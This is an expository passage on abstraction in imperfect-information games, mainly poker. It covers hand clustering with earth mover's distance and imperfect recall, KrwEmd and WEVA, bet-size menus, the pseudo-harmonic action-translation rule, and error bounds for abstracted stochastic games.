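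On the river no more cards can come, so each histogram has all its weight at one value and earth mover's distance reduces to the difference in strength. For this round, Johanson and colleagues sort the opponent's 169 possible starting hands into eight groups and record the probability of beating each group, instead of measuring strength against a random opponent. The same features distinguish hands earlier in the game. Before the flop, a pair of fours wins about 18 per cent of the time against the group of high pairs, and jack-ten suited about 32 per cent, even though their overall strengths are nearly equal.

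### When the player learns the result

Two hands can have the same histogram of final strengths even if those strengths become known at different times. Suppose two hands are each equally likely to end as a certain loser (strength 0) or a certain winner (strength 1), but the first is decided on the turn and the second only on the river. A player with the first hand can fold on the turn if the card is bad, while a player with the second must decide whether to pay for another round of betting without knowing if the hand will win.

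Potential-aware abstraction separates these hands. *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games*, by Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, introduced the method, which describes a hand by its probabilities of moving into each bucket of a later round. Working backwards, the algorithm first clusters river hands by strength, then describes each turn hand by its chances of landing in each river bucket, clusters those descriptions, and uses the resulting turn buckets to describe flop hands. The original method compared these descriptions by Euclidean distance, which does not account for how similar two river buckets are.

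*Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2014) used earth mover's distance instead and let the player forget earlier buckets. The method outperformed the previous best approach in no-limit hold'em. According to *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the method became part of DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, three programs that beat professional players.

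Richer features help most when there are enough buckets to use them. Gilpin and Sandholm found that expected strength gave better strategies in small abstractions, but distribution-based features overtook it as the number of buckets grew. Johanson and colleagues later compared five sizes of abstraction and similarly found that exploitability fell faster with size when they used histograms and the eight opponent groups.

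### Why a player should forget earlier cards

If each of the four betting rounds has ten buckets, a player with perfect recall remembers all four buckets on the river, which gives 10,000 possible sequences. Many of these sequences describe nearly the same present situation. A hand that began weak and became strong may now be as good as one that was strong throughout, but the program has to store a separate strategy for each.

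An imperfect-recall abstraction clusters all river combinations without regard to their earlier buckets. The player forgets the old buckets but remembers the bets. The 10,000 river buckets can then all be used to distinguish current situations, instead of separating similar ones by their history.

Forgetting also lets the analyst choose the number of buckets in each round. The total number of information sets limits a program, and each bucket adds one information set for every betting situation in its round. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues count 70 betting situations on the flop, 630 on the turn and 5,670 on the river, so removing one river bucket makes room for nine on the turn or 81 on the flop. They cut the river from 10,000 buckets to 9,000, which let them use 9,000 buckets on both the flop and the turn and merge only suit-equivalent hands before the flop. Under perfect recall,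 starting with those 169 pre-flop buckets would leave room to split each bucket into only four at each later round.

The three abstractions below each have about 57.3 million information sets. They use histograms for the first three rounds and the eight opponent groups for the river. Their strategies come from CFR-BR, a variant of CFR that restricts the player to the abstraction but lets the opponent use the whole game. CFR-BR searches for the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent.

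| Recall | Buckets before the flop, on the flop, turn and river | Exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 84.0 |
| Imperfect | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 89.8 |
| Imperfect | 169, 9,000, 9,000, 9,000 | 64.8 |

With the same number of buckets in each round, forgetting made the strategy slightly worse. The improvement came from being able to move buckets to earlier rounds.

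Johanson and colleagues also built twelve programs, six with perfect recall and six with imperfect recall, and played every pair against each other for ten million hands. Each program used one of three methods for the early rounds and one of two for the river. Every imperfect-recall program beat every perfect-recall program. The best one, which used histograms and opponent groups, won 24.8 thousandths of a big blind per hand against its perfect-recall counterpart. The choice of features mattered more under imperfect recall, where histograms and opponent groups beat the older strength measures by 18.9 thousandths, compared with only 2.7 under perfect recall.

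The results for exploitability were less clear. When Johanson and colleagues solved the abstract games with ordinary CFR, the best program and its perfect-recall counterpart were almost equally exploitable, at 282.4 and 282.9 thousandths. With the older strength measures, imperfect recall raised exploitability from 289 to 358 thousandths. CFR-BR gave lower exploitability in every case and favoured imperfect recall for five of the six combinations of features. These experiments support imperfect recall as a way to use a fixed amount of memory, but they do not show that losing information is harmless.

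Imperfect recall also removes some theoretical guarantees. An imperfect-recall game may have no equilibrium in strategies that assign one set of probabilities to each information set, and the proof that CFR converges no longer applies in general. Researchers have proved error bounds only for restricted kinds of forgetting. CFR still worked well in practice, and competitors adopted imperfect recall. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm combined it with earth mover's distance in a champion no-limit program. They also arranged the abstraction so that different computers could solve separate parts of it.

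### What total forgetting throws away

The usual imperfect-recall methods compare hands only by their present strength and what may happen next. *Automatic Public State Space Abstraction in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, Moravcik and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of what this misses. A pair of aces and a five-two can each make the best possible hand on some flop, and their histograms on those flops are identical, so the distance between them is zero. But aces are the strongest starting hand and five-two is one of the weakest, so any sensible player would have bet them differently before the flop.

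Schmid and colleagues focused mainly on public cards. In stud poker, where some of a player's own cards are face up, grouping by the whole hand alone would merge two hidden aces with two visible aces, although the opponent can see only the visible pair. To group flops in hold'em, they compared the 1,176 hands a player could hold on one flop with those on another, and found the matching with the smallest total distance. Using only flop histograms gave poor groups, so they averaged the distance between flop histograms with the distance between preflop histograms. For the aces and five-two, the preflop distance is 50.854 and the average is 25.427.

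One abstraction sorts the flops into 20 groups and then clusters hands within each group. In a no-limit game with stacks of 25 big blinds, it beat an abstraction with the same number of buckets and no special treatment of public cards, by 3.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand with 1,000 buckets per round and by 4.4 thousandths with 2,000. The gain is small, but the two abstractions differed only on the flop. Some of the groups were easy to recognise, such as flops with three cards of one suit.

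### Signal observation games

Fu, Yin and colleagues studied the loss more systematically in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, a 2026 conference paper. They first needed a model that separates cards from bets, because an information set in the standard extensive-form game combines both, and a hand of cards is not an object in the model.

A signal observation ordered game separates the signals from the betting. Chance reveals signals, such as cards, in a series of phases, with probabilities that depend only on earlier signals. Each player observes part of every signal. Any betting sequence is possible with any deal. The final signal ranks the players still in the game, and a better rank never gives a lower payoff. An information set therefore consists of what the player has seen of the signals and the betting so far. Merging cards combines different signal observations and leaves the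 betting sequence unchanged.

Within this model, Fu and colleagues define the resolution bound of an abstraction algorithm as the finest set of classes it could distinguish with any number of buckets. K-means cannot separate two hands with identical features, so its features determine its bound. A coarse bound shows a defect in the algorithm, but a fine one does not prove that the algorithm will work well.

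Leduc hold'em, the research game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings, shows how severe the loss can be. Each player has one private card, and one public card appears after the first round of betting. A pair wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. Ignoring suits, a player can be in nine situations in the second round. Grouping these only by how many of the four possible opposing cards the player beats, ties with or loses to leaves just three classes.

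One of these classes contains a jack with a public jack and a king with a public king, since both beat all four cards the opponent could hold. The two hands should still be bet differently. The player with the jacks may face an opponent who holds a king, and who might have raised with it earlier and be reluctant to fold. The player with the kings can face only a jack or a queen, which gives the opponent less reason to call. If the analyst also records the private card's strength in the first round, the nine situations fall into seven classes and these two hands are separated.

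Fu and colleagues made the same count for Texas hold'em. The third column gives the number of classes that remain if the analyst describes a hand only by its present and future results. The fourth gives the number that remain if the description also includes the hand's class in every earlier round.

| Round | Merged by suit only | Present and future results | With history added |
|---|---|---|---|
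| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The number of real situations grows with every card, but for an algorithm that ignores earlier rounds, the number of classes falls sharply on the river. There, it compares each hand with only 990 possible opposing hands, so many different hands have the same numbers of wins, ties and losses. Given 100,000 river buckets, such an algorithm could fill at most 20,687 of them.

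Fu and colleagues proved this bound for clustering by expected strength and for Ganzfried and Sandholm's potential-aware method. It does not cover every method that ignores history. For example, Johanson and colleagues' method, which uses eight opponent groups, can separate two river hands that beat the same number of opposing hands but not the same ones.

To measure the effect on play, Fu and colleagues invented Numeral211 hold'em, a game small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. It uses a 40-card deck without jacks, queens or kings. Each player gets two private cards, two public cards appear one at a time, and the best three-card hand wins. In the last of its three rounds, merging by suit leaves 62,020 classes. Grouping without history leaves 3,957, and grouping with history leaves 51,228.

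Strategies that used all the classes with history were almost as hard to exploit as those that merged only by suit. Strategies without history were much easier to exploit, whether both players used the abstraction or only one did. Expected strength and potential-aware clustering did worse still, with a tenth as many buckets in the later rounds as there were classes without history. However, the abstraction with history had about thirteen times as many classes in the last round as the one without, so its advantage could have come from size alone.

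### KrwEmd

KrwEmd, Fu and colleagues' next algorithm, allows a fair comparison because the analyst can choose the number of buckets. The classes in the earlier experiment were only labels, with no measure of similarity between them. KrwEmd replaces each label with the probabilities of losing, tying and winning against a random opposing hand if no one folds. It records these three numbers for the current round and each earlier one, so a river hand has twelve. In Texas hold'em, this distinguishes 577 million river classes, about 90 per cent of the number with full history.

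The distance between two hands is a weighted sum over the rounds:

D = w₀ × (distance now) + w₁ × (distance one round ago) + w₂ × (distance two rounds ago) + …

Each term is an earth mover's distance in which moving probability from a loss to a tie, or from a tie to a win, counts as one step, and moving it from a loss to a win counts as two. Suppose two hands both have a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but a round ago one had an 85 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent, with no ties. The present distance is 0. The past distance is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, because 45 per cent of the probability has to move two steps. With weights of 4 for the present and 1 for the past, the total is 0.9. An algorithm that ignored history would treat the two hands as identical.

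Fu and colleagues tested KrwEmd with four sets of weights in Numeral211. When KrwEmd had as many buckets as the 3,957 classes without history, weights that rose for earlier rounds worked worst, but even they gave less exploitable strategies than those classes did. KrwEmd also beat expected strength and the potential-aware method when each method had 100, 225 and 396 buckets in the three rounds. In this smaller abstraction, weights that fell steeply for earlier rounds (16, 4 and 1) worked best.

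These results are consistent with those of 2013. Perfect recall requires the analyst to keep hands apart whenever their earlier buckets differ, even if the difference matters little now. KrwEmd treats history as one more feature, so hands with different histories can share a bucket if they are otherwise similar enough. The player still forgets earlier buckets, so the abstraction has imperfect recall.

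KrwEmd took 341 seconds on average to cluster the hands in Numeral211, compared with 11 seconds for expected strength. The potential-aware method had not converged after 1,000 rounds of clustering, which took 1,428 seconds. Fu and colleagues expect KrwEmd's advantage to extend to full hold'em, but its river has about 39,000 times as many classes after suit merging. They list reducing computation as a goal for future work. Their experiments leave out the eight opponent groups, so it is unclear how much of the lost information those features already recover.

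### Clustering by the values of a rough solution

All of these methods start from the probability of winning at the end, which works well when every hand has a natural rank. Li and Huang wanted a method that also works in games without such a ranking. Some earlier researchers had trained neural networks to estimate the value of each hand, but this took billions of samples.

Li and Huang noticed that CFR ranks hands accurately long before it finds a good strategy for playing them. On three kinds of game, they compared the ranking of hands by expected value after ten iterations with the ranking after 50,000. The rank correlation was above 0.996, where 1 means an identical order, even though the strategies after ten iterations were still far from equilibrium.

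Warm-up Expected Value-based Abstraction (WEVA) uses this early ranking. It first runs a few passes of CFR on the full game. It then computes the expected value of each private hand at every decision point and puts these values into a list for each hand, weighting the first decision by 5, the next level by 1, then 0.5, 0.25 and so on. K-means groups hands with similar lists, and CFR solves the abstract game in which each group shares a strategy.

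A warm-up of ten passes over all 1,081 possible private hands in a hold'em river endgame involves 10 × 1,081 = 10,810 hand-passes. Solving an abstraction with 200 buckets for 2,000 passes involves 400,000 bucket-passes, so the warm-up adds only about 2.7 per cent to the computation.

Li and Huang tested WEVA on three kinds of endgame. The first was an ordinary no-limit river endgame. The second was a double-board game, in which two separate rows of five public cards each decide half the pot. The third was an artificial game with 500 hands, where every possible ending had a random payoff of 1 or −1 for each pair of hands. They averaged the results over ten random boards for each game.

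The double-board game shows why a single ranking can fail. Suppose one hand is certain to win the first board and lose the second, and another has an even chance of winning both boards or losing both. Each gets half the pot on average. A player with the first hand is sure of half the pot, so they can raise without risk. They get back what they add if the opponent calls and win the whole pot if the opponent folds. A player with the second hand may lose every chip they add. Merging the two hands forces them to have the same betting probabilities.

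The table gives exploitability with 200 buckets, in thousandths of the pot. Equity is the average share of the pot a hand would win against a random opposing hand.

| Features | Ordinary endgame | Double board | Random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.89 | 1.81 | 16.85 |
| Single rank | 2.02 | 16.98 | not applicable |
| Separate rank on each board | not applicable | 0.58 | not applicable |
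| Value at the first decision only, 50 warm-up passes | 2.20 | 2.87 | 7.84 |
| WEVA, 10 warm-up passes | 2.02 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| WEVA, 500 warm-up passes | 1.43 | 0.25 | 2.84 |

On the double board with 20 buckets, clustering by a single rank gave an exploitability of 72.6 thousandths of the pot, against 9.8 for equity and 8.0 for WEVA with ten passes. Using a separate rank for each board was much better, but someone had to notice that the game had two boards. WEVA did better still without this knowledge. Most of WEVA's benefit came from using values at later decisions, since clustering by the value at the first decision alone did worse than equity on both poker games.

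The improvement was smaller in the ordinary endgame, where a hand's rank already captures most of what matters. But rank does not reflect which cards the opponent can no longer hold. On a board with three hearts, a player with the ace of hearts and an unrelated low card has a weak hand but knows the opponent cannot have the best flush. This makes a bluff more promising at some later decisions, so the hand has different values there than other weak hands do.

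Li and Huang write that WEVA beats the other methods in every setting, but their table contains an exception. In the ordinary endgame with 200 buckets, WEVA with ten warm-up passes did worse than equity, at 2.02 thousandths against 1.89. With fifty passes it did better, at 1.71. The comparison also leaves out histograms over opponent groups and KrwEmd, so it does not establish that WEVA is the best available way to group river hands.

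A more basic limit is that WEVA needs to run CFR on the unmerged game first. All three test games were small enough for this, but full no-limit hold'em is not. Li and Huang suggest that when play reaches a new part of the game, a program could run a short warm-up on that part alone and then group the hands. The method also assumes that each player's private information is fixed from the start and short enough to list, which rules out games like mahjong, where players keep drawing hidden tiles.

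## Restricting the actions and interpreting moves left out of the model

Most of the size of no-limit poker comes from the betting, which merging hands leaves unchanged. Action abstraction shrinks this part of the game by limiting players to a chosen set of moves. For example, they might be able to bet only half the pot, the whole pot or all their chips. They still know exactly which cards they hold, whereas information abstraction, which merges hands, allows any legal bet but prevents players from telling some hands apart.

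The difference matters when a program uses its strategy in the real game. Every real hand belongs to some bucket, but a bet of 70 per cent of the pot may match nothing in the small model. Opponents also choose their bets but not their cards. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) point out in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* that an opponent can exploit a program just by knowing which bets it treats alike, whereas knowing which hands it merges is hard to use without also knowing how it plays them.

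In a two-player zero-sum game, dropping a player's own moves can only lower the payoff that player can guarantee, while dropping the opponent's moves can only raise it. If the model leaves out some of the opponent's moves, a real opponent may therefore do better than the solution predicts.

The model needs a limited menu of actions wherever a move includes an amount. Sandholm mentions bids in auctions, offers in negotiations and the resources that attackers and defenders commit in security problems. *Automated Abstraction of Large Action Spaces in Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, by Hawkin, adds how much to buy or sell and how far to move. The usual approach is to put the amounts on a grid. *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, by Kroer and Sandholm, studies how much this reduces solution quality. Grids grow quickly when a move has several amounts.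 For example, six amounts with ten levels each make a million possible moves.

### Setting bet sizes by hand and by self-play

Early no-limit programs used menus that experts wrote by hand, typically fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The choice of menu matters a good deal. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) cites a test by the DeepStack team in which a strategy whose menu also included half-pot and double-pot bets won 0.096 big blinds per hand against one without them.

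A pot-sized bet can be the wrong choice. In half-street Kuhn poker, the first player may bet or check, and the second may only call or fold. With a pot of 1 and a bet of size s, the first player's expected profit at equilibrium is s(1 − s) / (6(1 + s)). This is highest, at about 0.029, when s = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. It is zero when s = 1, so a player restricted to pot-sized bets gains nothing from being allowed to bet.

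Hawkin, Holte and Szafron (2011), in *Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, found a way to learn bet sizes during self-play. They replace the ordinary bets at each decision point with a single move called "bet" and keep all-in as a separate move. When a player chooses "bet", a teammate picks a low size L or a high size H. The teammate cannot see the cards, gets the same payoff as the player, and keeps its choice hidden from everyone. If it picks H with probability P, the average bet is (1 − P)L + P × H. Hawkin and colleagues proved that the players earn exactly what they would earn if this average were the only bet size besides all-in. Changing P therefore has the same effect as moving a single bet size between L and H, and the model needs only one extra state for each bet.

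Ordinary CFR did not converge on this enlarged game. Hawkin and colleagues kept CFR's rule for the players' own decisions but made each bet size change slowly by using a running average of the sizes the rule produced. In half-street Kuhn poker, the method settled at a bet size of 0.414.

They then tried Leduc hold'em with stacks of 400 antes, which has about 10^11 states with all bets allowed and 1,800 with one bet size plus all-in. When both players used pot-sized bets, the first player lost 0.072 antes per hand. Letting the first player's sizes vary between 0.8 and 1.5 pots cut this loss to 0.060, and letting the second player's sizes vary instead raised it to 0.078. Six of the 18 sizes that affected the result ended up between 1.4 and 1.5 pots, so the upper limit was probably too low for them. A follow-up, *Using Sliding Windows to Generate Action Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*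 (Hawkin, Holte and Szafron, 2012), let the range itself move. For no-limit Texas hold'em, this gave a menu about a third the size of a leading hand-made one, with a better game value.

*Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) applies a similar idea to moves with several continuous dimensions. Each player has a fixed number of candidate actions and a probability for each. At every step, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make the players less exploitable within the current candidates, and moves each candidate in the direction that raises its payoff against the opponents' current mix. Memory use stays constant, and the algorithm never searches the whole action space for a best response. It needs payoffs that change smoothly with the action, or a smoothed version of them.

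### Adding actions while solving

All these methods fix the number of actions in advance, and the right number depends on the computing time available. A small set of actions gives a decent strategy quickly, while a larger set takes longer but ends up with a better one. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) avoids this choice by starting with a small set and adding actions as the algorithm runs.

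The algorithm adds a bet to the model once doing so would lower average regret faster than continuing without it, for the same amount of computation. CFR drives average regret towards zero for actions in the model, but if an omitted bet would have earned 0.01 more on every pass, its average regret stays at 0.01 however long the solver runs. Each added bet also adds a branch to the tree, which slows every later pass.

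When a bet is added, the solver keeps its earlier work by proceeding as if the bet had always been available and the player had never chosen it. No earlier pass then went through the new branch, so the regrets in the rest of the tree stay correct. The solver still has to fill in how the opponent would have replied to the bet on those passes. With random replies, the player would seem to have missed large profits, and CFR would take a long time to correct this false regret. Brown and Sandholm instead solve a small auxiliary game, in which the player either enters the new branch or takes the average value they were already getting. The opponent's strategy in that game supplies the missing replies. If the player's regret is still higher than CFR's bound allows, the solver gives all earlier passes less weight.

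They proved that the method converges to an equilibrium of the full game, even one with infinitely many actions, because it eventually adds any omitted bet that keeps accumulating regret. The proof assumes perfect recall, so it does not cover the imperfect-recall card abstractions that most large poker programs used.

Brown and Sandholm tested the method on a version of Leduc hold'em where a player may bet any amount from 1 to 100 per cent of the pot. The best version of the method was less exploitable than fixed menus of two, three and five bet sizes at every point in the run, and it kept improving after the fixed menus had levelled off. A faster way to add a bet, which copies and rescales the regrets of a similar branch, did worse because it left more regret to correct. Leduc hold'em has only six cards, and Brown and Sandholm did not test the method on full hold'em.

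### Learning a menu for each situation

RL-CFR chooses a new menu at each point in the hand, treating the choice as a Markov decision process. The state is the public information, which consists of the shared cards, the chips and the betting so far. An action is a menu of up to three bet sizes, each at most five times the pot. Fold, call and all-in are always available as well.

RL-CFR solves the next part of the game twice, once with the chosen menu and once with a default menu of half-pot, pot and double-pot bets. The reward is the difference in expected payoff for the player about to act. Over many hands, a small neural network learns which menus give the largest gains. CFR still computes the betting probabilities, because good poker requires randomizing among bets and standard reinforcement learning usually settles on a single best action. The state leaves out the players' likely private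 cards because estimates of these change on every pass of CFR, and a menu that changed with them could stop CFR from converging.

Li and colleagues built RL-CFR on their own copy of ReBeL, an earlier algorithm that solves a few moves ahead with CFR and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that. Over 600,000 hands, RL-CFR beat this copy by 64 thousandths of a big blind per hand, plus or minus 11. Both used the same value network, so the gain came from the menus. RL-CFR also beat Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker competition, by 84 thousandths, while the ReBeL copy beat it by 18. The original ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45, so the copy was a fairly weak baseline.

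RL-CFR also won 23 thousandths per hand against a fixed set of six bet sizes while using about two-thirds of the computing time, so choosing a few suitable sizes worked better than offering more of them. The evidence on exploitability is thinner because Li and colleagues measured it only on the river, where it was 17 thousandths for RL-CFR and 20 for the ReBeL copy.

### Why rounding an opponent's bet is dangerous

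A real opponent can bet an amount that the model leaves out, however well the model's bets were chosen. Action translation is the rule for treating that bet as one in the model. Early programs rounded it to the closest one.

A toy game shows what can go wrong. The bettor has a king or a jack with equal probability, the defender always has a queen, and there is one round of betting. If the bettor bets the whole pot with a jack, they win the pot when the defender folds and lose the same amount when the defender calls, so this bluff gains nothing on average against a defender who calls half the time. The same bet with a king wins 1.5 pots on average, so a bettor who always bets the pot against this defender wins an average of 0.75 pots overall.

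Now suppose the defender is a program whose model contains only the pot-sized bet. It rounds bets of 0.5 and 1.5 pots to that size, so it still calls half the time. The bettor can bet 1.5 pots with a king, winning 1.75 pots on average, and 0.5 pots with a jack, winning 0.25 pots on average. This raises the bettor's overall average from 0.75 pots to 1 pot.

The damage is much greater over several rounds, because the program's record of the pot becomes wrong. Suppose two players with $1,000 stacks see a flop with $4 in the pot, and the program's model includes only pot-sized and all-in bets. The rounding rule that several competition programs used puts the boundary between two listed bets at the square root of their product. The boundary here is √(4 × 998), or about $63, so the program treats a $63 bet as a $4 bet. If it calls, the real pot is $130, but the program acts as if it were $12. On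 the turn, the opponent bets $349, which is just enough to count as all-in. To discourage bluffing, the program should call about 27 per cent of the time. In its model, however, the bet is $994 into a pot of $12, so a call rate of about 1 per cent is enough.

Schnizlein and colleagues wrote an opponent that plays this way without looking at its cards. They also tried randomised translation, where the program picks one of the two nearest listed bets at random, with the closer one more likely. The program keeps that interpretation for the rest of the hand so that its later decisions stay consistent. The table shows the opponent's winnings in dollars per hand, with blinds of $1 and $2.

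| Opponent | Against rounding | Against randomised translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its cards, overbets the flop, then makes a small all-in bet | 27.01 | −5.66 |
| Bets large with the best quarter of hands and small with the rest | 5.42 | 1.50 |
| Does the reverse | −5.16 | −0.95 |
| Plays an equilibrium with bets of 75 per cent of the pot | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Plays an equilibrium with bets of 125 per cent of the pot | −0.01 | −0.02 |

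A player who folds every hand loses $1.50 a hand. The rounding program lost eighteen times as much to an opponent that never looked at its cards. Rounding had nevertheless won the previous year's competition, because no other entrant tried to exploit it. Schnizlein and colleagues report that they could work out a program's rounding rule with high accuracy within 100 hands. In Leduc hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, randomised translation lowered it for all eight menus they tried. Even so, the program whose only bets were pot-sized and all-in still lost about 0.9 antes per hand to a perfect opponent.

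### The pseudo-harmonic rule

*Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2013) proposes a rule that most leading competition teams later adopted. Let x be the opponent's bet, and let A and B be the nearest listed bets below and above it, all as multiples of the pot. The program interprets x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

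and otherwise as B.

Sandholm gives five properties that a translation rule should have:

- It should leave listed bets unchanged.
- The chance of reading x as A should fall as x moves towards B.
- Multiplying every amount, including the pot, by the same factor should make no difference.
- The probability should change smoothly with x.
- It should change smoothly with A and B.

None of the earlier rules that researchers had seriously proposed has all five properties. Schnizlein and colleagues' randomised rule, for example, lacks the last one when A is near zero. For a bet of 0.1 pots with A = 0.01 and B = 1, it gives both listed bets a weight of about 0.09, so after scaling the weights to add up to 1, the program picks each bet half the time. If A is 0 instead, it never picks A. For the same bet, the pseudo-harmonic rule picks A with probability 0.83 when A is 0.01 and 0.82 when A is 0.

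Splitting the probability in proportion to distance also satisfies all of these properties, but it is easy to exploit. Suppose the menu has a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet of 100 pots, and the opponent bets 50.5 pots, halfway between them. The defender then treats this as a pot-sized bet half the time, so in the toy game it calls about 25 per cent of the time, when the right rate is about 2 per cent. A bettor with a king would profit heavily from the extra calls.

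The toy game shows where the formula comes from. If the bettor bluffs with x pots and the defender calls with probability c, the bluff earns (1 − c) − cx, which is zero when c = 1/(1 + x). The program's solved strategy calls with probability 1/(1 + A) against A and 1/(1 + B) against B. For its overall calling rate against x to be right, f must satisfy

f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) = 1/(1 + x),

and solving for f gives the pseudo-harmonic rule.

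With A = 0.5 and B = 1, the program reads a bet of 0.75 pots as a half-pot bet with probability (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7, and otherwise as a pot-sized bet. It calls two-thirds of the time against a half-pot bet and half the time against a pot-sized one, so its overall calling rate is 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7. This equals 1/(1 + 0.75), so a bluff of 0.75 pots has zero expected profit.

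The rule can also help in choosing which bet sizes to include in the model. Brown and Sandholm's five fixed bet sizes were the minimum, 1/7, 1/3, 3/5 and the whole pot. If the minimum is treated as zero, the break-even calling rates for these sizes are 1, 7/8, 3/4, 5/8 and 1/2, which are evenly spaced.

In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and a small bluffing game, the pseudo-harmonic rule was less exploitable than earlier rules. It also performed competitively against the no-limit programs from the 2012 competition. Ganzfried and Sandholm also found that, paradoxically, a program can improve if its menu includes bets that are never optimal and leaves out some that are. One plausible reason is that the program also uses the menu to interpret its opponent's bets, so a bet it should never make can still be a useful reference point.

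### Where the derivation stops applying

The toy game assumes that the bettor's hand is certain to win or certain to lose, but this assumption matters little. Suppose instead that a bluffing hand wins one time in five, whether the bettor checks or the defender calls, and that there is no further betting. The break-even calling rate against a bet of 0.75 pots is then 64.0 per cent, and the pseudo-harmonic rule gives 63.8 per cent.

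The more serious assumption is that the hand ends after the call. Any translation that replaces one bet with another leaves the program with the wrong pot for the rest of the hand. If the program with only pot-sized and all-in bets uses the pseudo-harmonic rule against the $63 bet, it still treats that bet as a $4 bet about 11 per cent of the time, with the same consequences as before. The rest of the time it treats the bet as all-in, and if it calls, its model contains no further decisions, even though each player has $935 left to bet.

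Translation also makes the program respond as if the opponent held the hands that would bet A or B in the model, but the opponent may bet x with different hands. Schnizlein and colleagues warn that equilibrium probabilities are precisely tuned to the game that produced them, so mixing two sets of them can have unpredictable effects.

The pseudo-harmonic rule has less justification outside poker. Sandholm suggests that the approach also applies to bids, offers and security resources. The five properties may carry over, but they also allow rules that are easy to exploit. The pseudo-harmonic rule differs from those because it is based on the cost of a bluff relative to a pot. An analyst modelling an auction would need to find the equivalent break-even condition for bids.

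In 2015, Sandholm described translation as a significant weakness even in poker, because it left the best no-limit programs highly exploitable by clever bet sizing. When playing Slumbot, RL-CFR avoids translation by computing a new strategy whenever Slumbot makes a bet outside RL-CFR's model.

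## How far the solution of a small game can be wrong in the large one

The error bounds for merging states in a Markov decision process do not carry over to games, because a real opponent can act differently in states that the abstract model merges, or make moves that the model lacks.

Suppose an analyst models matching pennies but gives the opponent only one move, heads. The matching player always shows heads and expects to win every round, but loses every round to a real opponent who shows tails. The model's payoffs for heads are exactly right, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

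Abstraction can also change the equilibria. In a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, an equilibrium of the abstract game may be far from every equilibrium of the ground game. Different equilibria can also have different payoffs, so it matters which one the solver finds, whereas all optimal policies of a Markov decision process have the same value.

A bound for games therefore has to cover deviations. Suppose every player uses a lifted strategy, and then one player switches to the best strategy in the ground game, which may be one that the abstract game cannot express. The amount this player gains by switching is the deviation gain.

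### Reward errors and transition errors

In 2012, Sandholm and Singh published general bounds for Markov games in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*. Basilico and Gatti had already proved bounds for one special class, patrolling games. Sandholm and Singh's result applies to games that last a fixed number of steps, with any number of players and general-sum payoffs, and it handles state aggregation and action abstraction together. As in a homomorphism of Markov decision processes, one map groups the states and further maps relabel each player's actions in each state. To lift a strategy to the original game, a player may split the probability of an abstract action in any way among the ground actions that map to it.

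Two errors measure how far the abstract game is from the true one at each step. The reward error is the largest difference between a true reward and its abstract counterpart, over all states and all combinations of actions. The transition error is the sum, over all abstract next states, of the largest difference between the true and abstract probabilities of moving there.

With k steps left, a player's true value under any lifted strategies differs from the abstract value by at most

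f(k) = Σ (reward error at each step) + Σ (transition error at each step × W),

where W is the highest value the player can have in the abstract game one step later. The transition error needs this multiplier because a wrong probability costs more when more is at stake afterwards.

Sandholm and Singh then prove that the deviation gain from a lifted equilibrium is at most 2k × f(k) if the abstract strategies are in equilibrium from every state onwards. A deviating player may treat merged states differently, which the abstract game cannot represent, so the proof changes one decision at a time. If the player changes only the present action and then returns to the lifted strategy, the abstract game can represent the change, and the player gains nothing there. The abstract values of the old and new strategies may each be off by up to f(k), so the change gains at most 2f(k) in the ground game. The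 player can make such a change at each of the k steps, so the total gain is at most 2k × f(k).

### A two-stage example

A search party is chasing a fugitive. In the first stage, it takes one of two roads. One gets it to the fugitive's village in time with probability 0.50, and the other with probability 0.54. Otherwise the fugitive escapes. The fugitive is equally likely to be in either of two villages, and both sides know which. In the second stage, the fugitive hides in the mill or the barn, and the party searches one of them. In the first village, searching the right building always finds the fugitive if it is the mill, but only 90 per cent of the time if it is the barn. In the second village, these rates are reversed. The party gets 1 for a capture, and the fugitive gets 1 for avoiding it.

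The analyst merges the roads into one that succeeds with probability 0.52, and the villages into one where searching the right building succeeds with probability 0.95. In the equilibrium of the merged game, both sides choose a building at random, and the party captures the fugitive with probability 0.52 × 0.95 / 2 = 0.247.

The reward error in the second stage is 0.05. The first stage has no rewards, but the probabilities of arriving and of being too late are each off by 0.02, so the transition error is 0.04. The party's highest abstract value in the second stage is 0.475, so f(2) = 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.475 = 0.069. Its deviation gain is therefore at most 2 × 2 × 0.069 = 0.276. The fugitive's highest value is 1, which it gets by escaping, so f(2) = 0.05 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.09 and the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.09 = 0.36.

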